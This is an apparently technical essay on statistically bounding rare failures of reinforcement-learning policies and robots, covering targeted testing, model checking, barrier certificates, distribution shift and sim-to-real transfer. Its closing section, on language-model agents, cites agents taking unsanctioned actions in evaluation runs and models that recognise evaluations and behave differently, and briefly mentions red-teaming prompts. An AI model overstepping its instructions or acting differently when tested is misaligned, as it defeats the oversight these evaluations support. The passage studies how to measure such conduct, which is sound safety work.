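Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it takes for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true p in 95% of evaluations. On the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. On the driving task, it took 750 with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. The gain is much smaller than for the search because the search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes noticeably to p.

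They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After the random evaluation, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the evaluator could only have picked among those at random. The predictor-based estimates quickly identified the weak versions and led to one that was more than three times as reliable. Picking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not rise steadily over training. As with any selection, a certificate for the chosen version would need fresh test episodes.

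### Failures that the predictor overlooks

An evaluation that is correct on average can still be wrong when it is run only once. Suppose the robot also fails in every layout with a mirrored wall, and 0.1% of layouts have one. None of its predecessors had this problem, so the predictor assigns these layouts the usual failure probability of one in a million. The true p is then about 0.00125, five times what the gap alone contributes.

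In a test of 1,000 episodes with this predictor, the robot meets a mirrored wall 0.67 times on average, and in 51% of evaluations it never meets one. In those evaluations, the evaluator sees about 83 failures in the gap and estimates p as 0.00025, with a standard error of about 10%. Nothing in the data shows that this estimate is five times too low. An ordinary random test would have been slightly more likely to include a mirrored wall.

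Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give some reasons why it may be limited. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, and the humanoid predictor raises its estimate for poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running a random test of equal size and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes. In the example, however, 1,000 random episodes would produce three or more failures only 13% of the time, so the evaluator would still usually report the wrong number.

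They confirmed that their estimates were reliable by comparing them with the true failure probabilities, which they measured with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. The predictor is needed only when an evaluator can't run that many episodes, and the evaluator then has to trust that the new policy fails in the same ways as its predecessors.

### Mixing targeted and ordinary episodes

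A 2026 method by Dietrich and colleagues, which DNV describes, reduces this dependence on the predictor. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untested points, with a measure of uncertainty for each prediction. The Gaussian process estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe starting conditions, and the evaluator runs new tests where they will be most informative, usually near that boundary. The final test draws some episodes from the likely failure region and the rest from the ordinary test distribution.

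Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. If half of the episodes come from the test distribution, every starting condition is at least half as likely as in an ordinary test, so no weight can exceed 2. Because the weights are bounded, testers can compute an upper confidence bound on p as well as an estimate. DNV reports that the estimates varied less and the bounds were tighter than with standard random testing in two tasks, braking a car behind another vehicle and keeping a drone within a range of heights. DNV adds that the guarantee depends on the simulator, the test distribution and the statistical conditions of the method.

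There is a limit to how low such a bound can be if it must hold even when the predictor is wrong. Suppose half of 3,000 episodes are drawn at random from the test distribution, and none of the 3,000 fails. If the predictor misses a failure region that has probability r under that distribution, about r/2 of the episodes will reach it. The chance that no episode reaches it stays above 5% until r is 0.2%, so no valid 95% bound can be below 0.2%. If all 3,000 episodes were random, the bound would be 0.1%. Targeted testing can tighten the bound for a policy with known failures because it measures their frequency more precisely. But for a policy with no observed failures, only relying on the predictor can bring the bound below the one from random testing.

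The same distinction applies to language models, where the starting condition is the prompt. Red-teaming is a failure search in which people or programs write prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. An invented prompt has no usable weight, because nobody knows how often users would type it. An evaluator could avoid this problem by using a predictor to filter a large log of real prompts, since the procedure of Uesato and colleagues requires only samples from the test distribution, not the probability of a particular prompt. The evaluator could train the predictor on data from earlier checkpoints of the model, but developers use safety training to remove the failures those checkpoints show, so the remaining failures may look quite different.

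### A model built from sampled transitions

Counting failed episodes doesn't show how each failure came about. Suppose the robot crashes only if it misjudges a turn, then skids, then brakes too late, and each step has a 1% chance once the previous one has happened. A crash is a one-in-a-million event, but each step is common enough to measure in episodes that have already reached the step before it.

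Model-based statistical model checking uses this. In Meggendorfer and colleagues' description, the evaluator estimates the probability of every transition between states, gives each estimate a confidence interval with its own share of δ, and computes the range of failure probabilities consistent with all the intervals. If the robot makes 50 errors in 5,000 samples of each step, the upper bound on each step's error probability is about 1.35%, and the product of the three bounds is about 2.5 in a million. This takes 15,000 short samples. Getting the same bound from whole episodes would take 1.2 million episodes without a crash. Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 compared with earlier methods of this kind, by using better intervals and making better use of the known structure.

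The method assumes finitely many states and a next state that depends only on the current state and action. To use the structure, the evaluator must also know which transitions are possible. The saving in the example also requires a simulator that can start in any state, because a robot that always starts at the beginning reaches the braking step only once in 10,000 episodes.

If the evaluator knows that a state exists but has no samples from it, the intervals for its transition probabilities run from 0 to 1. The calculation then allows for failure there with probability 1, so an unvisited state can add at most the probability of reaching it to the calculated failure probability. However, a transition missing from the evaluator's list gets a probability of zero, even if it ends in a crash.

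An incomplete description of the states can be just as harmful. Suppose the camera is dirty in 1% of episodes, and all three errors occur in those episodes and never in others. If the simulator draws a new camera condition for every sample, the error rate at each step is still 1% and the bound is still 2.5 in a million. But the real robot's camera stays dirty for the whole episode, so it crashes in 1% of episodes, 4,000 times as often as the bound allows. Including the camera's condition in the state would solve the problem, but the evaluator would have to think of including it.

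### Barrier certificates and the scenario approach

A barrier certificate can cover episodes of any length. It is a function h that assigns a number to every state, and the states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set that contains no failures. If every step that starts in this set also ends in it, a policy that starts there can never fail. For the robot, h could be its distance from the nearest hazard minus the distance it needs to brake. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this lets the evaluator check a condition on individual states instead of reasoning about all possible trajectories.

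The condition has to hold at every state where a step could leave the set, because a single exception could let the policy leave. An evaluator with only sampled data can't check this directly. The scenario approach replaces the infinitely many conditions with a finite number of random samples, called scenarios, and bounds the probability that a new sample would violate the condition, though the strength of this guarantee depends on what counts as a sample.

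*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) applies the scenario approach to whole episodes. When no episode violates the safety property, its bound equals the binomial bound for zero failures, so the scenario approach doesn't reach rarer failures here. Meggendorfer and colleagues similarly proved that one scenario-based method for estimating transition probabilities is a weaker version of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

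Cloete and colleagues also extend the bound to a policy that has not been run, by limiting the importance weights as with logged data. If no action becomes more than α times as likely under the new policy, the bound grows by a factor of αᵀ over T steps. With α = 1.01, that factor is 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, so they recommend the method for short episodes.

If the samples are single transitions, a small violation probability no longer guarantees a safe episode. If at most 0.1% of transitions violate the barrier condition, a 1,000-step episode could still contain one violation on average. To limit failures to 0.1% of episodes by this bound, at most one transition in a million can violate the condition. Showing this takes about three million independent samples without a violation, and successive steps of the same episode are not independent.

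The source of the sampled states also matters. If the evaluator draws positions evenly from the whole room, 0.1% of them may violate the condition. But if those positions are in a doorway that the policy always drives through, every episode fails.

Fitting the barrier to the samples makes the bound weaker still. In the formula that Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use, each adjustable parameter after the first counts like an extra violation. A barrier with 11 parameters that no scenario violates is therefore treated like a record with ten failures. At 90% confidence and ε = 0.05, it needs 306 scenarios instead of 45. (Their approximate formula gives a bound of zero for a barrier with one parameter and no violations, so the exact binomial sum is the better choice.)

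Prashant and Easwaran combine the scenario approach with a directed search. They fit a strict and a lenient barrier to the same episodes, generate new states that lie between the two, and continue training from those states. This narrowed the range for the violation probability from 11–41% to 9–18% on a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% on a cart balancing a pole. The upper bounds of 18% and 15% are still far above the rates of rare failures.

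Their method assumes that every starting state is safe. The longer version of the paper, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, also states the assumption that episodes after deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. If the robot starts elsewhere, it may spend its time in states that the scenarios hardly covered, and the bound doesn't limit how often it fails there.

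Knowing the dynamics allows a much stronger guarantee. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how the system responds to each disturbance and which disturbances are possible, but not how likely they are. The evaluator first computes a set of safe states that the system can never leave, whatever disturbances occur, then uses sampled disturbances to bound the chance that the system fails before reaching this set. The guarantee has no time limit because the system stays safe forever once inside the set. It also covers states in the set that no sample has visited, because the computation includes all of them.

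This guarantee requires a complete list of possible disturbances. If a disturbance stronger than any on the list can knock the system out of the set and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, the chance that it occurs at least once in a million steps is 63%. Gaussian noise, the usual model for random disturbances, violates the assumption because it has no maximum size.

### Smoothness and unvisited states

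Another way to draw conclusions about unvisited states is to assume that nearby states are similar. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. For example, the robot's distance from the nearest hazard has L = 1, because moving one metre changes it by at most one metre. If the robot is half a metre from the nearest hazard, every position less than half a metre from the robot is outside the hazards, including positions it has never visited.

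Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply this to a rover on unfamiliar ground. A state s is safe if g(s) ≥ h, where g is an unknown measure of safety and h a threshold. The rover can add s to its safe set if there is a state s′ in the set with

l(s′) − L · (distance from s to s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is a lower confidence bound on g(s′) from noisy measurements. The rover must also be able to reach s from the safe set and return. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, without a single violation.

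The guarantee requires an initial set of safe states, exact knowledge of where each action leads, and the value of L. Suppose l(s′) is 2 units above the threshold and the evaluator takes L to be 0.5 per metre. The algorithm then classifies every state within 4 metres as safe. If the ground actually changes by up to 2 units per metre, a state 4 metres away could be 6 units below the threshold.

Murali and colleagues consider L easier to estimate from data than the corresponding quantity for Gaussian processes. But measurements at visited states give only the average slope of the ground between them. Apart from measurement noise, the steepest slope in the data can't exceed L and may be far below it. Estimating L from that slope will therefore tend to make the safe set too large, and a narrow crevice between two measured points would not appear in the data.

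In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) address the harder case of unknown dynamics. They write that safety is impossible to certify without structural assumptions about the dynamics. This is consistent with the binomial bound, which needs no such assumptions but does require running the policy first, whereas Vignola and colleagues want every policy to be safe before its first episode on the real system.

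They assume that the true dynamics differ from a known model by a smooth function, and that the evaluator knows a limit B on that function's size and roughness. Their algorithm draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts only policies that meet a tightened cost limit in all of them. With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the truth, and a policy that is safe in all of them is then safe in reality. The required number is

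M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −m(B²/2 + φ) ) )

where m is the number of state variables and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With m = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, this is about 66,000 versions for B = 2, but about 11 billion for B = 4. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and observe that far fewer versions are enough in practice. Their experiments, including some on real hardware, support this, but with fewer versions the safety of the policy rests on that experience instead of the theorem.

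The guarantee also covers expected cost, so it allows occasional episodes with high cost. It also requires at least one policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics the initial assumptions allow. If B is too small, all M versions may be wrong in the same way. This could easily happen with a robot that bumps into obstacles, because its motion changes abruptly on contact. A smooth model fitted to free driving would predict that the robot passes straight through the obstacle.

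### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification covers every input in a specified region, whether or not it came up during evaluation, and makes no assumption about which inputs are likely. The guarantee fails if the region leaves out inputs that occur in use, for example because the sensor noise is larger than the evaluator specified. It also covers only the property the evaluator wrote down, so a robot verified never to drive forward into an obstacle could still turn left into another one.

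Verifying whole episodes also requires a model of the surroundings. Marzari and colleagues point out that the calculation overestimates the range of possible states more as the episode gets longer, until the range may include failures that can't happen. The proof also holds only for the model, so a robot proved safe can still slide into a hazard if the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one.

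Language models are even harder to verify. Many verifiers rely on the network being piecewise linear, but the attention mechanism in Transformers, the networks behind most language models, is not. The model's output also depends on a long and variable text history, which is hard to describe as a region of inputs.

For small networks, some verifiers can list the inputs that lead to an unsafe action instead of only reporting whether one exists. Marzari and colleagues compare several of these tools. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe region, while a method that relies partly on sampling found 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds. On three reinforcement learning tasks, the approximate methods found between 75% and 90% of the unsafe region.

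The size of an unsafe region doesn't determine the probability of failure, because the policy may enter the region constantly or never. But the evaluator can use the list to choose where to start test episodes, including in situations that neither random testing nor the policy's predecessors would have revealed. As with the narrow gap, the evaluator can then bound the chance of failure in such a region separately, however rarely ordinary episodes reach it. If an approximate method misses part of the unsafe region, that part won't be tested this way.

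## When deployment differs from the evaluation episodes

Directed searches, models and plain random tests all bound the failure probability under conditions the evaluator specified, but an operator needs to know the failure probability in deployment. If the floor is more slippery or the camera is worse than in the tests, the robot may fail far more often, and test episodes alone cannot bound the increase.

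### The total variation inequality

Let P be the distribution of episodes in the test and Q the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of | Q(A) − P(A) |

A failure is one such event, so

failure probability in deployment ≤ failure probability in the test + TV(P, Q)

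If the test gives an upper bound U with confidence 1 − δ and the total variation distance TV(P, Q) is known, then U + TV(P, Q) is an upper bound for deployment with the same confidence.

The distance is also the share of probability that would have to move to turn P into Q. Suppose the robot has completed 2,995 episodes without a failure, so its failure probability is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the distance between evaluation and deployment is 1%, the bound for deployment is 1.1%. Three million episodes without a failure would reduce U to one in a million, but the bound for deployment would still be just over 1%.

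The real failure probability can rise by this full amount. For example, the robot that fails only when the target is in the narrow gap faced that placement in 0.1% of test episodes. If the operator rearranges the room so that the target is there in 1.1% of episodes, the robot fails eleven times as often.

Small differences in the dynamics add up over an episode. If the distribution of the next state differs from the one in the test by at most η in total variation distance at every step, the distance between whole episodes of T steps is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ. For 1,000 steps, the bound is about 1% when η = 0.00001 and about 63% when η = 0.001.

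The evaluator rarely knows the distance, and even a known distance can be useless. Suppose the friction coefficient, which is part of an episode's starting conditions, is always 0.50 in the test and 0.51 in deployment. No episode can then occur in both, so the distance is 1 and the inequality doesn't rule out any failure probability, even though the robot may drive almost identically.

A limit on how much more likely each kind of episode becomes in deployment can be more useful. If none is more than twice as likely as in the test, the failure probability can at most double, by the same reasoning as with limited importance weights, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2%. No such limit exists if deployment can produce a kind of episode that had zero probability in the test, because the ratio of the two probabilities is then not finite.

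### Sensor noise, new layouts and delays

The noise tests in *CORE-RL* show how large the difference can be. Santhosh and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the robot's observations, scaled to the range of each reading. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the simple robot in the Goal task had these failure rates over 10,000 episodes per noise level:

| Observation noise | Task failed | Budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound on either |
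|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 31.0% | 11.2% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| 0.10 | 62.0% | 15.2% | 67.4% | 68.5% |

The policy that passed without noise fails thirteen times as often at a noise level of 0.05. Most of the new failures are uncompleted tasks, but the robot also exceeds its hazard budget five times as often. The inequality implies that the distance between the two episode distributions is at least about 36%. More noise-free episodes would have brought the first upper bound closer to 2.9%, but would not have shown how noise affects the policy.

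If a fraction s of deployed episodes had sensor noise of 0.05 and the rest had none, the average failure rate would be about 2.9% + 36% × s. It would exceed 5% if more than about 6% of episodes had a noisy sensor.

Noise also changes which policy has the lowest combined failure rate. Without noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy has the lowest rate of the four policies tested on this task, and plain TRPO has the highest, at 12.3%. At a noise level of 0.05, plain TRPO has the lowest rate, at 26.3%. It still exceeds the hazard budget more than twice as often as the TRPO-Lagrangian policy, so the choice between them depends on how much the operator cares about avoiding hazards compared with finishing tasks.

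Other changes had very different effects. For the car-like robot with its own TRPO-Lagrangian policy, the combined failure rates were:

| Change from the original test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Mass and friction each up to 25% higher or lower | 4.6–5.3% |
| Every action delayed by five steps | 4.2% |
| "Mild" change of layout | 18.9% |
| "Hard" change of layout | 15.8% |
| Observation noise of 0.05 | 74.1% |

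This order would have been hard to predict. Increasing or decreasing mass and friction by a quarter barely matters, while a new layout roughly quadruples the failure rate, and the "mild" change is worse than the "hard" one. Santhosh and colleagues describe the policy as unreliable under delay, but their detailed results suggest the opposite. Without action noise, the policy narrowly fails certification with no delay and passes with delays of one, two and five steps, though the five-step delay reduces its average reward from 23.4 to 18.6.

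Noise levels also need units. Uniform noise at a level of 0.05 raises the failure rate of the simple robot's policy to 25%, but a different kind of disturbance, strictly limited to 0.06 on each component, barely raises it above the rate without noise. The two numbers probably use different scales, so a certificate that states only "noise up to 0.06" could badly mislead an operator.

*CORE-RL* addresses this problem by testing a grid of conditions and certifying only those that pass, a set called the operational design domain. This is a sensible use of episodes, since 10,000 at each of nine settings are more informative about deployment than 90,000 at one. But the guarantee holds only at the tested settings. *CORE-RL* tests no noise levels between 0 and 0.05, and the policy goes from acceptable to unacceptable somewhere in that interval. The operator also has to establish that the real sensor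 stays within the certified set, which no simulated episode can show. Santhosh and colleagues leave testing in a real deployment to future work.

### Many episodes on a few layouts

A test can also misrepresent deployment because it contains too few different situations. Suppose the evaluator draws 20 layouts at random and runs 1,000 episodes on each. If none of the 20,000 episodes fails, the usual formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.015%. But episodes on the same layout share its hazards, so the evaluator has only 20 independent draws of a layout. The correct bound on the share of layouts that would produce a failure in 1,000 episodes is

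1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

If the robot always fails on 13% of layouts and never on the others, there is a 6% chance that it fails on none of the 20 evaluation layouts. The wrong formula would then give a bound of 0.015% for a robot that fails in 13% of episodes.

Most cases are less extreme, because a layout usually makes failure more likely without making it certain. Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between layouts. It is 0 if all layouts are equally difficult and 1 if the robot either always or never fails on each one. With L layouts and m episodes on each, the estimated failure rate is about as precise as one from this many independent episodes:

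L·m / ( 1 + (m − 1)·ρ )

With ρ = 0.1, the 20,000 episodes are equivalent to 198 independent ones. Running a million episodes on each layout would raise this only to 200. The formula is for estimating a rate. An evaluator cannot use it to adjust the result of a test that had no failures, because such a test gives no information about ρ.

In a simulator, where a new layout takes no longer to set up than an old one, the evaluator should draw a fresh layout for every episode. On real hardware, running several episodes in each layout can be worthwhile. If setting up a new layout takes an hour and an episode takes a minute, about 23 episodes per layout give the most precise estimate for the time spent when ρ = 0.1.

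### Guarantees for a new task

Repeated episodes are also useful when a customer will use the robot in one place for a long time. A warehouse owner cares about the failure rate in their own warehouse, not the average over all warehouses. The natural guarantee is then that, with high confidence, at least a certain share of new warehouses will each have an acceptable failure rate.

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak et al., 2021) introduces algorithms with guarantees of this kind. The algorithms treat each environment as a separate Markov decision process, train on some of them, and give probabilistic guarantees for new ones from the same distribution. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) points out that this analysis assumes exact knowledge of the policy's performance in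 each sampled environment. An evaluator normally has only an estimate from episodes.

Schnitzer and colleagues account for both sources of uncertainty. They call each environment a task, and a task can have its own dynamics, goal and starting conditions. Let J be the policy's average performance on a task, for example its success probability, and B the level that the user requires. The certificate has the form

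with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks have J ≥ B.

The evaluator draws n tasks at random and runs the policy for several episodes on each. They then compute a lower confidence bound on J for each task, with error probability β, and count the k tasks whose bound is below B. If all the bounds were correct, J could be below B on at most k of the n tasks, and the evaluator could use that count to bound the share of bad tasks. But some bounds may be wrong, so the theorem uses the probability that at least K of the n − k bounds at or above B are correct, with K chosen to give the best certificate.

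Their experiment in a small grid world used 200 tasks with 1,000 episodes each, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001. If all 200 lower bounds exceed B, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that at least 92.8% of new tasks will too. If J were known exactly, the guarantee would be 97.7%.

For a threshold B fixed in advance, a shorter argument closes nearly all of this gap. Let r be the share of tasks that are really below B. Each of these gets a lower bound below B with probability at least 1 − β, so a randomly drawn task has a lower bound below B with probability at least (1 − β)r. The Clopper–Pearson calculation gives an upper bound U on that probability from the k tasks out of n, and therefore

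r ≤ U / (1 − β)

For 200 tasks with k = 0, this is 2.3%, so we can say with the same 99% confidence that at least 97.7% of new tasks meet the requirement.

If the mobile robot completed 1,000 episodes without failure in each of 200 random layouts, the certificate would show that at most 2.3% of new layouts have a failure probability above 0.92%. More episodes per layout would reduce the 0.92%, but only more layouts would reduce the 2.3%. The certificate does not limit how often the robot fails on those layouts.

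Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of task. In the grid world, a policy had to cross one of two bridges whose slipperiness varied between tasks. Two simulated walking robots varied in mass and size, and a fourth policy followed instructions about which zones to visit or avoid and in what order. The researchers repeated the sampling ten times for each setting and compared the average certificate with a reference from ten million episodes per environment. The certified share stayed below the reference every time and was often close to it, especially where most tasks met the requirement. Ten repetitions are far too few to check an error rate of 1%, so the confidence level depends on the proof.

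They also distinguish this guarantee from one about the next episode. A doctor who will use a policy once on a new patient needs to know the probability that the episode goes well, accounting for chance in both who the patient is and how treatment unfolds. For that guarantee, each sampled patient provides one independent observation, no matter how many treatments the evaluator simulates. An industrial robot that occasionally slips in a new warehouse may be acceptable if it performs well over the long run, and repeated episodes help in that case.

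The sampled tasks have to come from the distribution the policy will face. Twenty warehouses that agreed to a pilot are not a random sample of all customers, since customers with awkward buildings may have declined. Schnitzer and colleagues list the transfer from simulation to reality as future work, because deployment tasks may come from a different distribution than simulated ones.

### From the simulator to hardware

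Robots usually face this change of distribution because developers train and test them in a simulator and then build the real robot. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) took policies from simulation to real hardware for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and a cart that balances a pole. They set limits on position, speed and tilt for both.

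Their method trains a policy for a small region of starting states and tests it on random starts from that region. Any failures go into the training set, and the policy has to pass a new test after retraining. Once it passes, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process. The final regions were 6 times as large as the initial ones for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor.

The test used ε = δ = 1%, which requires 459 clean episodes by the binomial formula. Passing it supports 99% confidence that at most 1% of simulated episodes from the region violate a limit or earn less than a stated reward. This claim applies to a fixed episode length, uniformly drawn starting states and the simulated disturbances. If every attempt used the full δ of 1%, the confidence for the whole series of tests is below 99%.

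They then ran two final policies on real hardware, one trained without noise and one with small random errors in its observations and actions. The cart started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 metres from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing on it. Both policies balanced the pole in all six conditions and ended close to the target. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage, again with and without the fan, and both policies completed the course.

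This is encouraging, but there is little evidence from hardware. The published results give one return per policy for each of the cart's six conditions. If each return comes from a single run, six successes give a 95% upper bound of 39% on the failure probability, and this bound assumes the conditions were random draws from actual use. The evidence that the real cart fails in at most 1% of episodes therefore comes almost entirely from the simulator.

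A direct test would have been feasible for the cart. An episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds, so 459 episodes take about two and a half hours, plus the time to reset the cart. The same test could be expensive for a quadrotor that may crash.

A simulator cannot reduce the number of hardware episodes needed unless the evaluator assumes something about its accuracy. Suppose a policy practically never fails in simulation. Showing that its failure rate is at most one percentage point higher on hardware would also show that it fails in at most 1% of hardware episodes. Without further assumptions, that takes 299 hardware episodes without a failure at 95% confidence, the same number as without a simulator. Simulated tests are still useful for rejecting bad policies without running them on hardware, because a policy that fails often in simulation probably has little chance on hardware.

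Other results from the study show that a certificate obtained in simulation can miss large differences in performance on hardware. Both final policies for the cart passed at the same 1% level, but on hardware the one trained with noise settled in 58 to 86 steps, while the other took between 699 and the full 1,000. A third controller, which had been proven stable for a simplified linear model, failed on the real quadrotor when the fan was on.

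Curcio and colleagues also tried the policies from the first training stage, which had passed the same test on the smaller region. One of the two cart policies failed to stabilise the real cart, and neither quadrotor policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator. Even a change of simulator was therefore enough to make certified policies fail.

They conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer and propose its size as a measure of readiness. The idea is plausible, since a real robot that drifts from its simulated path is more likely to remain in a large region than a small one. But the comparison involves only four early policies, and the final policies also had more training. Apart from the controller with the mathematical proof, the only policies they ran on hardware were those that had passed verification, so the study cannot show how much worse the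 rejected ones would have done.

### Language-model agents

The same calculations apply to language models trained with reinforcement learning to act as agents. An episode is then one run, in which the model receives a task and some tools and works until it finishes or reaches a limit. Runs can be long and expensive, so evaluators often have only a hundred or so.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent draws from one distribution, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be 4.0% to 14.6%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 13.5%. If none of the 122 runs had included an unsanctioned action, the one-sided upper bound would still have been 2.4%.

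The 122 runs combine different models and tasks. If the runs are independent, the interval is still reasonable for the average over exactly these models and tasks, but it does not describe any single model. Suppose all ten incidents came from one model with 30 runs. Its rate would be 33%, with an interval from 17% to 53%, while the other models would have no incidents in 92 runs and an upper bound of 3.2%. If three-quarters of users then chose the first model, the expected rate in use would be about 25%, well above the whole interval for the combined runs.

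Repeated runs on the same task raise the same problem as repeated episodes on one layout. If the 122 runs covered 12 tasks with about ten runs each, and ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 33 independent runs. Ten incidents in 122 runs would then be about as informative as three in 33, which gives an interval from 2% to 24%. The evaluator can reduce this problem by using more tasks with fewer runs on each, and can show where the incidents occurred by publishing the counts for every combination of model and task.

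The interval is also a poor guide to ordinary use if evaluators write tasks that tempt an agent to overstep its instructions. Such tasks may be rare among users' requests, so the rate in deployment could be much lower. It could also be higher, because users give agents tools, permissions and long-running work that no test included. The total variation distance between the test and deployment task distributions may be close to 1, and the inequality then gives no useful limit in either direction. Drawing test tasks at random from records of real use would bring the distributions closer, provided the evaluator could reproduce each task's tools and environment.

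A model that recognises an evaluation and behaves differently during it breaks the assumption that test and deployment episodes are alike, even if the tasks are identical.
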